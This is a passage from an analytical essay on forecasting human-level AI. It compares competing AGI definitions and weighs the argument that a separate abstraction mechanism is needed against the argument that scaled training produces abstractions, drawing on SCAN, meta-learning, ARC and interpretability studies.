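Chollet holds that general intelligence is a matter of degree, because systems differ in the range and difficulty of the tasks they can learn and in how efficiently they learn them. People have limits too. They are good at finding a short route through a few points, but when researchers asked for the longest route, they did worse than a very simple rule of thumb. Deutsch's supporters can answer that people overcome such limits with paper and computers. Chollet grants that tools and teamwork help, but considers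 the gains incremental and well short of universality.

The case for treating generality as a matter of degree seems stronger for forecasting performance. Even if Deutsch is right that some jump separates people from current machines, machines might match people on a stated range of tasks before making that jump.

### Competing standards for human level

Human-level AI is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), but companies and researchers mean different things by it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese article on why people hesitate to call GPT-6 AGI, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once included a second test based on profits of around $100 billion.

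Whether a machine meets a standard based on work depends on how reliable its work has to be. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 Astra can work independently for 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. It also depends on what employers pay for, so a change in the economy could change whether the same machine counts as AGI.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures abilities instead of economic value. To count as AGI, a system must match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of intelligence and gives each a weight of 10%. They include knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, several kinds of memory, vision and speed. A score of 100% signifies AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scores 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scores 57%. The definition's website lists the same scores, which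 leave out the much stronger models of 2026.

Little of GPT-5's shortfall involves abstraction. Of the 43 points it lost, only three were in on-the-spot reasoning, which includes discovering the rule behind a set of examples, and two were in visual reasoning. Its largest single loss was in long-term memory storage, where it scored zero out of ten because it could not retain what it had learned from one day to the next. A system can therefore fall well short of this standard even if it forms abstract concepts as well as people do.

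Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that with equal weights, a system with no long-term memory storage loses only ten points. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, not just a good average. If we multiply GPT-5's ten scores and take the tenth root, instead of taking their ordinary average, its total falls from 57% to zero. Zero seems too harsh, because a person with severe amnesia may forget a conversation within minutes and still reason well, although most jobs would be out of reach.

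Google DeepMind has proposed two schemes that avoid a single pass mark. One, the 2023 paper *Levels of AGI*, grades systems by comparing them with skilled adults. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper grades narrow and general systems separately, so a chess program can be rated superhuman without being general.

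The later framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), compares a system with a sample of people on ten mental faculties, including learning, attention and social cognition, and reports a profile of the results. A system might score below the human median in some faculties or above it in all ten. According to Huxiu, Google DeepMind finds that current models outperform most people in mathematics and factual memory but lag behind in learning from new experience and reading social situations.

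A fourth standard, based on Chollet's definition, requires a machine to learn any skill a person can learn, from as little experience. For a fair comparison, both must reach the same level of skill on the same range of tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that developers can't easily meet this standard by adding training data, because it measures how much data the system needs. The paper also warns that a test built from one kind of abstract puzzle may measure only skill at such puzzles.

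### The claim that machines are already there

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in Nature by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), answers yes. They argue that we should judge machines by the kind of evidence we use to judge people. Johnson's summary for the University of California describes three tiers of this evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold medals in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which Chen and colleagues don't require because few people ever achieve it.

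Chen and colleagues conclude that leading language models have passed the first two tiers. The evidence for the first tier includes a March 2025 test, reported by Briefly, in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. The case has become stronger since they published it in February. In August, according to Huxiu, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved ten open problems in mathematics, and the company released proofs that a computer can check. Chen and colleagues also criticise sceptics who respond to every success by predicting failure at the next step.

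Chollet had already challenged the premise that the same evidence should count equally for people and machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it using a general ability that would also be useful for other things. A chess computer can play well without any such ability, because its programmers did the general thinking. This objection is less persuasive for a system that does well in dozens of fields and on problems nobody had solved before, since nobody could have stored the solutions to those new problems in advance. It still applies when medals and exams are used as evidence of abilities they don't test, such as retaining what one learns at work.

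Hendrycks and colleagues' standard leads to a different verdict, since GPT-5 scores 57% on it. The two sides disagree more about how much a general intelligence may lack than about what the models can do. Chen and colleagues say that general intelligence comes in degrees, so they can accept large gaps that a checklist would count as failure. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that definitions based on performance could become so loose that existing systems pass trivially. The comment in Nature mentions a survey from March 2025 in which 76% of leading researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The respondents made this prediction before most of the recent progress.

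*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that at a September 2026 briefing OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believes the company has reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualifies. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him at the same briefing calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and concludes that the term is now a marketing tool. Within about ten days, according to Huxiu, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not quite there, and its research chief, Mark Chen, put it at 80% of the way. Without a stated standard, these remarks are weak evidence about what Astra can do.

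### Which people set the standard

Even if we agree on a list of tasks, the standard for human level depends on which people we compare the machine with. Few adults can translate Finnish into Korean, so a machine that gets a single sentence right beats the median person, but it has to translate well to beat the median professional translator. A standard based on paid work usually compares the machine with specialists, because they do that work.

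Combining specialists also raises the standard for human level. Suppose ten experts each score 90% in their own field and 30% in the other nine. Each averages 36%, but a machine that has to match the best expert in every field needs 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly reject such a composite and require only what well-educated individuals can commonly do. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports a similar gap for that benchmark's puzzles, where the average person scores 60% but at least two people solved each one.

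Being above the median in every faculty is much harder than being above it in one, so the median is a more demanding standard than it sounds. The table shows what share of people would meet three possible standards, assuming that scores in each faculty follow a bell curve. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the true shares should be closer to the last column than to the middle one.

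| Standard | If the faculties were unrelated | If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Above the median in one given faculty | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| Above the median in all ten | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 |
| In the top 1% in all ten | 1 in 10^20 | about 1 in 100,000 |

If human level means scoring above the median in all ten faculties, and scores in those faculties correlate at 0.5, ten out of every eleven people would be below human level.

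## The view that a separate mechanism for abstraction is needed

People who would fall short of those standards can still hear a new verb once and then use it correctly in sentences they have never heard. Some researchers think a machine needs this ability to reach human level, and that current training does not reliably produce it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People generalize systematically from a few examples. Once they have learned something, they can apply it to every case of the same form.
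2. To do this, a learner needs rules with variables, or models of the world whose parts it can recombine.
3. Neural networks that train on prediction do not reliably acquire such rules or models.
4. A machine therefore needs something more before it can perform at human level.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that a machine must generalize as people do to perform as well as they do. Someone who expects stored knowledge to compensate for weaker generalization would reject that assumption.

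### How well people handle new combinations

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) made the classic version of the argument in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They called human thought systematic because the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand others. In an example from *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026), anyone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann".

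Fodor and Pylyshyn also defended a bolder claim, that people can in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences, just as someone who can add can in principle add any two numbers. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, advocates of neural networks, had pointed out that people struggle with sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed limited memory, since people easily follow "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", which also puts one clause inside another. Systematicity is easier to defend because it doesn't assume unlimited ability.

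For a long time, the evidence about people came mainly from thought experiments. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, measured the ability directly. They taught 25 people an invented language in which some words name coloured circles and others are operations on them. If "dax" means red, then "dax fep" means red, red, red, because "fep" repeats the circle before it three times. "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it. Participants saw 14 examples and had to work out ten new instructions, some of which combined several operations. They gave exactly the right sequence 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the answer was longer than any in the examples. Guessing would have succeeded at most 2.8% of the time.

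These results support the first premise, but people were not perfectly systematic. About a quarter of their errors came from treating every word as the name of a single circle. They were also adults with decades of experience with language, games and school exercises. Lake and Baroni point out that children are not born with an adult's ability to combine functions, and that people need years of education to reason systematically in mathematics or programming. People learned this language from only fourteen examples, but nobody knows how much earlier experience they needed to learn it that quickly.

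### Whether this takes rules or models

A variable is a placeholder in a rule, such as x in "to do x twice, do x and then do x again". The rule works the same way whatever x is. Such rules save storage in language much as the carrying rule does in addition. With 1,000 verbs and 50 modifiers like "twice", a learner needs 1,050 entries, one for each word, instead of 50,000, one for each pair.

The psychologist Gary Marcus made variables central to his criticism of neural networks in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). In one of his examples, a simple network is trained to copy binary numbers using only even ones, which all end in 0. It gets the last digit of odd numbers wrong because it learned each position separately, and no training example had a 1 in the last position. A person would guess that the output is always the same as the input.

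Other researchers emphasise models of the world. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Gershman, 2017) discusses a network that trained on the Atari game Frostbite for about 924 hours of play and still did much worse than a person with two hours of practice. A person who understands how the game works can also switch immediately to a new goal, such as finishing with the lowest possible score. The network had only learned which moves bring points, so it would need retraining.

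The Gradient's *Strong AI Requires Autonomous Building of Composable Models* retells an old story about a wasp that leaves a stunned cricket at the edge of its nest while it checks inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket, the wasp drags it back and checks the nest again, and may repeat this 40 times. Even a simple model of the situation would let the wasp infer that it didn't need to check the nest again.

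Similarity can sometimes substitute for a rule, which is a problem for the second premise. If a network represents "jump" in nearly the same way as "walk", what it has learned about "walk twice" can carry over to "jump twice" without an explicit variable. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, also objected that Fodor and Pylyshyn wrongly assumed that networks lack structured representations, when researchers had been trying to add them for years.

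Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could behave systematically. Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate Fodor and Pylyshyn's point with a language of only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A mind could use this language perfectly by storing a list of all four, but the list would not explain why every mind that has one of the sentences also has the other three. A rule that builds sentences from a, b and R does explain it. But a more complicated rule could allow aRb and forbid bRa, so rules make systematicity the default without guaranteeing it.

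*Systematicity redux* describes the dilemma this creates for people who see networks as a rival theory of the mind. A network without such rules fails to explain why thought is systematic, while a network that has them is just one way of running a rule system, and so not a rival to one. This matters a great deal in psychology, but a forecaster mainly needs to know whether the machine gets things right. For that purpose, a network that has learned to follow rules is as good as a program with the rules written in.

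### The SCAN experiments

Much of the evidence for the third premise comes from a set of tests called SCAN, which Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity*. SCAN has 20,910 commands in simplified English, each with one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump twice" means JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" means a left turn followed by a jump. Lake and Baroni tried 180 designs of recurrent network, a type of neural network that reads one word at a time and was standard before transformers.

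| Test | What the networks trained on | What they then had to do | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% of all commands | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Length | Commands that take up to 22 actions | Commands that take 24 to 48 | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" | "Turn left" by itself, and full use of the other verbs | Longer commands with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "Jump" | "Jump" by itself, and full use of the other verbs | Longer commands with "jump" | 1.2% |

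The networks did too well on the random test to have simply memorised commands. One got about 93% right after training on only 4% of the commands, or about 840.

The difference between "turn left" and "jump" helps explain the failures. Commands such as "walk left" also include a left turn, so the networks were trained on that action in many combinations, but on JUMP only in the one-word command. Lake and Baroni measured how similar the commands were inside one network, on a scale with a maximum of 1. "Run" scored 0.73 with "look" and 0.65 with "walk", while "jump" scored no more than 0.15 with anything. Similarity could not replace a variable here, because nothing in the training showed that jumping was like running.

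Lake and Baroni acknowledge that this may have been too little evidence for any network, so they added some longer commands with "jump" to the training. Accuracy on the remaining commands rose to 38.3% with eight added, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. Someone who knows that "jump" is a verb and understands "twice" would need no such examples. Networks with high scores could still make odd mistakes. One handled "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left".

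Later work raised the scores. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) found that well-tuned networks generalize to some degree. By 2025 many methods had nearly perfect scores, but *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) notes that they need extra artificial training data or major design changes that nobody has shown to work beyond such tests. In *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025), a system that combines a network with explicit patterns scored 99.59%, while ordinary transformers trained on SCAN still failed to generalize to longer commands.

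### Practice instead of new parts

In their 2023 study, Lake and Baroni kept an ordinary transformer, with about 1.4 million weights, and changed its training. It trained on 100,000 short lessons, each with its own small invented language. In each lesson, it received some examples and had to predict the answers to new instructions. Because the meanings of the words changed between lessons, the network had to work them out from the examples. This is called meta-learning, or learning to learn. Lake and Baroni then froze the weights and tested the network on the language they had taught to people, which they had kept out of training.

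The network from the best of ten training runs got every instruction right when it gave its most probable answer. When it picked answers at random according to the probabilities it assigned them, it was right 82.4% of the time, close to the 80.7% for people. On answers longer than those in the examples, it scored 77.8%, against 72.5% for people. It also made some of the same kinds of mistake as people, but that is less impressive because Lake and Baroni had deliberately put such mistakes into its training at roughly the human rate.

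A version of the method also reduced the error rate on SCAN's "jump" test from 99.27% to 0.22%. This counts against the third premise, since Lake and Baroni added no symbolic machinery. But the same network had a 100% error rate on the length test. Lake and Baroni concluded that the method works when a new problem resembles those in training, and that meta-learning alone will not enable a standard network to generalize beyond such problems.

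Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the network failed on some instructions even within the language that people had learned. They wrote 100 new instructions at random and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 of them, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. They used a version trained only on correct answers, so it wasn't copying human mistakes. It could learn a word that repeats a circle two to eight times, as in its training, but not one that repeats it nine times or just once. When they retrained the network without any words for "four times", it could not reliably learn one, although its training had included words for "three times" and "five times".

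The most telling failure comes from Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*. They retrained the network and got a similarly high score, 95.2%, on the standard test. Then they gave it examples of two operations, one that reverses the order of its inputs and one that keeps it, and of how to combine these operations in pairs. On longer instructions that used reverse, keep and reverse again, the network never gave the right answer. About 80% of its answers would have been correct if all three operations had been reversals. Yet when they posed the inner part and the outer step as separate problems, the network got both right 98.8% of the time.

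The lengths and types of rule in this test were within the range of the network's training, so the limits Lake and Baroni acknowledged do not explain the failure. Willkomm and colleagues think the network fits new words into familiar patterns without working out the rules. The standard test rarely shows the difference, because 178 of its 200 new languages combine types of rule that had already appeared together in training.

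This is good evidence that a system can score high without having a general rule, but weaker evidence about the best current systems. The network is tiny compared with a language model, and neither team tested people on its new problems. Willkomm and colleagues suspect that large models have the same weakness and that the variety of their training data hides it, but their experiments don't test this.

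Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* objects more broadly that later language models lack most of the flaws Marcus had listed in earlier ones. Marcus replied, much as György and colleagues do, that such fixes do not solve the underlying problem.

Occasional failures matter however that dispute is settled. If a job has 100 steps and a system gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the job without error only 37% of the time, assuming errors are independent and never corrected. At 99.99% per step, the figure is 99%. People make mistakes too, so a machine can reach human level without perfect rules if its errors are rare enough or it can catch them.

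### What different researchers would add

Marcus wants systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and operations on variables. Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Gershman also want machines to start with some of young children's basic understanding of objects and other people, and use it to build models of what causes what.

François Chollet proposes searching for a program that solves the problem, using a neural network to guess where to look. If there are 50 basic operations and the solution takes six steps, there are about 15.6 billion possible programs. If the network can narrow each step to three promising operations, only 729 remain, but the search will fail if an operation the solution needs has been excluded.

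Some evidence suggests that program search and neural networks help each other. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a program search with no neural network that solved 13.33% of a public set of puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, the second version of Chollet's test. Combined with the network that had won the previous year's contest with 24%, it scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. But adding program search did not remove the difficulty with harder puzzles. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, surveyed 82 approaches and found that program search, neural networks and combinations of the two all scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on the first version.

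Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, wants machines to learn world models at several levels of detail. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes networks that predict an abstract summary of what will happen next and leave out unpredictable details. A machine with such a hierarchy of models could plan the way people do. Someone going from New York to Paris first decides to go to the airport and catch a plane, then works out how to get a taxi, and doesn't plan each muscle movement in advance.

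Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks an agent has to keep forming new abstractions while it is in use. *The Oak Architecture*, the NeurIPS abstract for one of his talks, outlines a five-step design. A baby in a video that Sutton showed at MIT in May 2026 can illustrate the steps. The baby notices that a toy makes a sound, which is a new feature of its world. It sets itself the problem of getting the sound again, learns how to do so, learns what usually happens when it does, and uses that knowledge in later plans. Each solution can lead to new features, and so to new problems.

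According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), Sutton can't yet show a large-scale example of the design. It needs networks that keep learning without forgetting old skills or losing the ability to learn new ones, and Sutton said researchers have needed such a method for 40 years.

These proposals conflict. Sutton argues that building in human knowledge helps at first but eventually holds progress back, whereas Lake and his co-authors recommend starting machines with some basic knowledge. LeCun's networks would still learn by prediction, so he would not accept the third premise as it stands. He objects to what current models predict and how they represent it. A forecaster therefore can't treat all these researchers as agreeing that the same part is missing. If something is missing, their disagreement also makes it harder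 to estimate how long it will take to find.

### Marcus's response to GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, Marcus saw signs of the kind of mechanism he had been asking for. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had kept notes on objects, rules and plans in an algebraic shorthand while playing unfamiliar puzzle games. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus wrote that he had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade and found it "extraordinarily vindicating" to see an OpenAI product create and manipulate them. Nine months earlier, he had argued that language models would probably never deliver the revolution their developers promised, as Axios reported in *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025).

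The notes support Marcus's second premise, because a system that handles unfamiliar games well appears to use symbolic models to play them. But they are also evidence against the third. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, no programmer wrote the shorthand or built a symbolic part into the network. ARC Prize reports similar behaviour in other models, though their notes are less precise. This suggests that the behaviour comes from how developers now train reasoning models. If ordinary development can produce the missing mechanism, the argument gives forecasters no reason to allow extra years for a breakthrough.

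Marcus reasonably complains that little is known about how Astra works, so a special component or training aimed at symbolic models can't be ruled out. He could also say that a network with a notepad already combines a network with symbols, which is what he has been recommending. On that reading, machines do need something more, but that was a place to keep notes, which developers already knew how to provide.

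It is also unclear how much Astra relies on the notes. Astra scored much higher with the harness that preserved its hidden reasoning, which suggests that the notes leave out information it uses. Researchers could change one rule in the notes and see whether Astra's next moves change to match.

Marcus calls the robustness of this ability "THE key question", and the experiments on smaller networks support his asking it, because a network that handles each part of a problem may still fail to combine them. The puzzle games have fixed rules and definite goals, and Marcus suspects that Astra will have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He expects it to do best where answers can be checked, and the mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 are consistent with that. But he describes his response as very tentative. At the end of 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a former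 OpenAI policy researcher, made a bet about ten tasks for AI, and when Marcus wrote about Astra he knew of no system that had succeeded at any of them.

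## The view that training produces enough abstraction

Astra's symbolic notes are what some researchers would have expected, because they think ordinary training can produce all the abstraction a machine needs. Their argument has four steps:

1. To predict a large and varied body of data well, a model needs what amounts to a short description of it.
2. Short descriptions of such data consist largely of abstractions, like the carrying rule for addition.
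3. Larger models, more varied data and further training by trial and error find more of these abstractions.
4. Developers can therefore reach human level without adding a separate mechanism.

### Where the argument comes from

Sutton (2019) concluded in *The Bitter Lesson*, from 70 years of AI research, that general methods that make use of computation work best in the end, by a large margin. Computing keeps getting cheaper, so far more of it is available soon after a typical project ends. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed, which would make building in human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. On this view, designing a symbolic component by hand is a poor use of effort. The essay leaves open which general method will produce abstraction.

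When OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020, the writer Gwern Branwen argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that intelligence comes from simple units and simple learning algorithms, applied to varied experience on a large enough scale. GPT-3 was 117 times larger than GPT-2 and had been trained only to predict text, yet it could learn new tasks from a few examples, which nobody had designed it to do.

Branwen uses addition to explain why scale would produce rules. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up, so early in training, storing sums is the easier solution. But text from the Internet contains far too many sums to store. As training goes on, a general method of addition becomes the simplest way to keep predicting the data. GPT-3 also did not get through its training text even once, which made memorizing less useful because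 it usually had to predict passages it had never seen.

The same essay describes what a model has left to learn after the easy patterns. A model with no information about the text needs 8 bits to encode each character. Using letter frequencies lowers this to about 5 bits, and using a vocabulary lowers it to 3 or 4. People achieve about 0.7. Much of the remaining gap comes from rare mistakes that each add very little to the average. For example, a model that can't tell whether Janelle is "he" or "she" uses one extra bit in a sentence of 73 characters, or 0.014 bits per character. Mistakes about whether a person in a story is still alive add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. Branwen concludes that eliminating the last bits is what requires reasoning.

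The small gain a model gets from each piece of reasoning is also a reason to doubt the argument, because the model might never learn to reason. Branwen raises this worry and two others: that training would take more text than exists, and that models would go on absorbing facts forever. Branwen thinks GPT-3 largely answered these doubts.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the first two steps a more mathematical form in a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, transcribed in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*. Any method of prediction can be used to compress data, since a good prediction leaves fewer bits to record. Sutskever considers a very good compressor that receives two files together. Suppose one file lists the temperature on 1,000 days in Celsius and the other lists the same temperatures in Fahrenheit. If there are 64 equally likely temperatures,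 each file takes 6,000 bits alone. A compressor that discovers the conversion formula can store one file plus the formula, which might take 100 bits, for a total of 6,100 bits instead of 12,000. The 5,900 bits saved measure what the files have in common.

If the first file is a large part of the Internet and the second is a set of exam questions with answers, the patterns in the first should help with the second. This would explain why a model that trains only to predict text gets better at tasks it wasn't trained for. Sutskever supports this with a theorem about the shortest program that outputs the data. No compressor's output can be shorter than this program by more than the number of bits needed to write the compressor down. No general procedure can find the shortest program, but Sutskever suggests that training a neural network is a miniature version of the search. A network is a circuit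 that can run small programs, and training looks for one that fits the data.

That last link is an analogy, and the theorem doesn't cover it. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* offers some direct evidence. It studied grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and much later, often suddenly, begins to get new cases right. The study measured complexity by how far each network could be compressed. Complexity rose during memorization and fell as the network began to generalize, so in these cases training did move from a long description to a shorter one.

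There is less direct evidence that trial and error also finds abstractions. Branwen cites video game experiments in which agents trained on hundreds of levels learned each level separately and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen.

### Where Sutton and Sutskever parted from it

By 2025, neither Sutton nor Sutskever thought that scaling up existing methods would be enough. Sutton called large language models a dead end. The host's best reconstruction of his reason, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025), is that these models can't learn on the job, so they will need a new architecture however large they become. A follow-up episode, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), adds that they depend on human data, which can't grow the way computing power does. Someone can therefore accept *The Bitter Lesson* and still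 think that language models are the kind of method it argues against. The host replies that imitating people and learning by trial and error work well together, so a model that starts with human text can go on to learn from experience.

Sutskever's change of emphasis is more striking, since Branwen had named him among the few people who believed in scaling. In November 2025 he told Patel, in the interview *Ilya Sutskever*, that an age of scaling had lasted from about 2020 to 2025 and a new age of research was beginning. He said that text for pre-training will run out, and that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but not transform everything, because models generalize "dramatically worse than people". He suspects that some principle of learning is missing and says he has ideas about it that he can't discuss.

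Both men still expect a machine to learn its abstractions, not to have symbols built in, but they reject the claim that more of the same training will produce enough of them. Yet AI's mathematical successes of 2026 show that performance rose quickly despite whatever is missing. Those successes are weaker evidence about the kinds of work Sutskever had in mind, such as fixing one bug without bringing back another.

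### Symbols inside a language model

If training produces abstractions, researchers should be able to find them. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked inside Llama3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights that anyone can download. They gave it short patterns of randomly chosen words, such as "cat lamp cat" and "sun door sun", followed by "cup road". The right answer is "cup" because the pattern is ABA, while other problems used the pattern ABB. The model got 95% right. Since the words were random, it could not rely on which words usually go together.

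The study traced the answer to three groups of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one place in the text to another. Heads in the early layers compare the words within each example and mark the last one as an A or a B. Heads in the middle layers use these marks to predict that an A comes next. Heads in the later layers find the word that fills the A position in the unfinished example and return "cup".

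To check that the early heads track roles and not words, the researchers used pairs of problems such as "lamp cat lamp" and "cat lamp lamp". Both end in "lamp", but it is an A in the first and a B in the second. When they copied the heads' activity from one problem into the other, the model shifted towards the answer that the other pattern requires, which should not have happened if the activity recorded only the word. The researchers also switched heads off, starting with the ones they had identified, and the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. To get the same effect with the other heads, they had to switch off nearly all of them.

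This is some of the best evidence against the claim that networks need built-in variables. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, it also supports the older claim that abstract reasoning requires variables of some kind. The variables here are not fully abstract, because the early and middle heads keep some information about the particular words. That may be why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others.

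Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, asked where such variables come from. They trained small transformers from scratch on the same kind of pattern, then changed each network's internal record of the role from A to B or from B to A. The flip rate is the share of problems in which this change makes the network give the other pattern's answer. A high rate means the network relies on the role.

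| What the training varied | Less variety | Flip rate | More variety | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different training examples | 200 | about 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Different words | 100 | 5% | 500 | close to 100% |
| Different rules (with 100 words) | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

The networks trained on 100 words and two rules solved new problems of the same kind, so an ordinary test would not have distinguished them from the networks that used roles. When Li and Webb kept training them long after they had reached high accuracy, their flip rate rose sharply. This matches the order Branwen described, in which a network learns a shortcut first and a rule later.

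The design of the network mattered much less. Even a simple network with no attention heads reached a flip rate of 100%, although it needed about twice as many training steps. But these small transformers reproduced only the first of Llama's three stages and applied the rule differently. Li and Webb suspect that the other two stages require a greater variety of rules. Willkomm and colleagues' experiment with reversing and keeping suggests that variety of the wrong kind may not be enough.

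Real language models may show a similar development from one generation to the next. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes research on neurons that are active in several languages. In newer models, more neurons are shared across languages, and switching them off harms performance disproportionately. The trend follows a model's age more closely than its number of weights, which suggests that better training contributes as well as size.

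### Sixteen hundred new puzzles

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of abstractions than simple patterns like ABA, using puzzles in the style of Chollet's ARC. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. An earlier set, ConceptARC, grouped puzzles of this kind under 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "count", but had only ten puzzles for each. It had also been public since 2023, so models might have trained on it.

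The new study generated puzzles automatically by combining a grid layout, a way of selecting objects, and an action to perform on them. For instance, one program selects the objects inside a yellow rectangle and colours them green. The researchers made 100 puzzles for each concept, checked all 1,600 by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous. Each puzzle has three worked examples and ten test grids, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

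The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.48% of the test grids. It did well on finding the centre of something (83.27%) and poorly on counting (33.30%) and on judging whether things are the same or different (36.27%). It solved at least one test grid in 93.21% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.17%.

The last figure can be compared with two extremes. If the model had an independent 63.48% chance of solving each grid, it would get all ten right in about 1% of puzzles. If it always solved either all ten grids in a puzzle or none, it would get all ten right in 63.48% of puzzles. The actual result lies between the two. The model seems to have a reliable rule for some puzzles and, for many others, a method that works on only some grids. Some failures could also be slips in carrying out a correct rule. Few can be due to impossible puzzles, because in 68.88% of all puzzles every test grid was solved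 by at least one model.

These numbers do not measure how well the best AI systems abstract. Mondorf and colleagues tested only models whose weights are public, so that others could repeat the work. The largest had about 120 billion weights, and the study did not include the strongest commercial models. It also compared the models with each other, not with people, so its results don't show how far the models were from human level.

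To see how the models represent the puzzles internally, the researchers then recorded a model's activity just after it read the third example and checked which puzzles produced similar activity. In a middle layer of Qwen3.5-27B, the activity for a puzzle was closer to that for a puzzle with the same action than to that for one with a different action 73.4% of the time, where chance would give 50%. For puzzles with the same intended concept, the figure was 64.5%. Visual resemblance explains little of this, since the figure for actions fell by less than two percentage points when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike.

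So the model groups puzzles more by what happens to the objects, such as moving or recolouring them, than by the idea the designers had in mind. This may suit the task, since someone who has to produce the right grid may benefit more from noticing that two puzzles both involve recolouring than that both involve containers. But the evidence is weaker than Yang and colleagues' because nobody altered the model's internal activity to see whether its answers changed, so the model might form these groups without using them.

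The study also trained a tiny network of 18 million weights directly on the puzzles. It solved 17.59% of the test grids when trained on three examples of each puzzle, and 77.4% when trained on 24. The network's design was the same both times, so the low score with three examples came mainly from a shortage of data. With 24 examples, it solved all ten test grids in 58.3% of puzzles, more than any of the large models, though they had only three examples of each puzzle and no training on these puzzles.

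### Whether people really learn from less

Sutskever bases the objection he considers most fundamental on that need for data. A 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data that a language model trains on. Sutskever told Patel that the teenager knows much less, but knows it more deeply and doesn't make the mistakes that models make. A learner driver is ready after about ten hours of practice. Sutskever compares current models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does very well, and most people would expect that student to have the better career.

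A natural reply is that the comparison leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that prepared people before they were born. Sutskever accepts this for vision, hearing and movement. He remembers that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, though he had spent most of his time at home. But people also quickly learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He infers that people have a better way of learning. This is plausible but not certain, because mathematics and programming may draw on older abilities such as language, planning and a sense of space.

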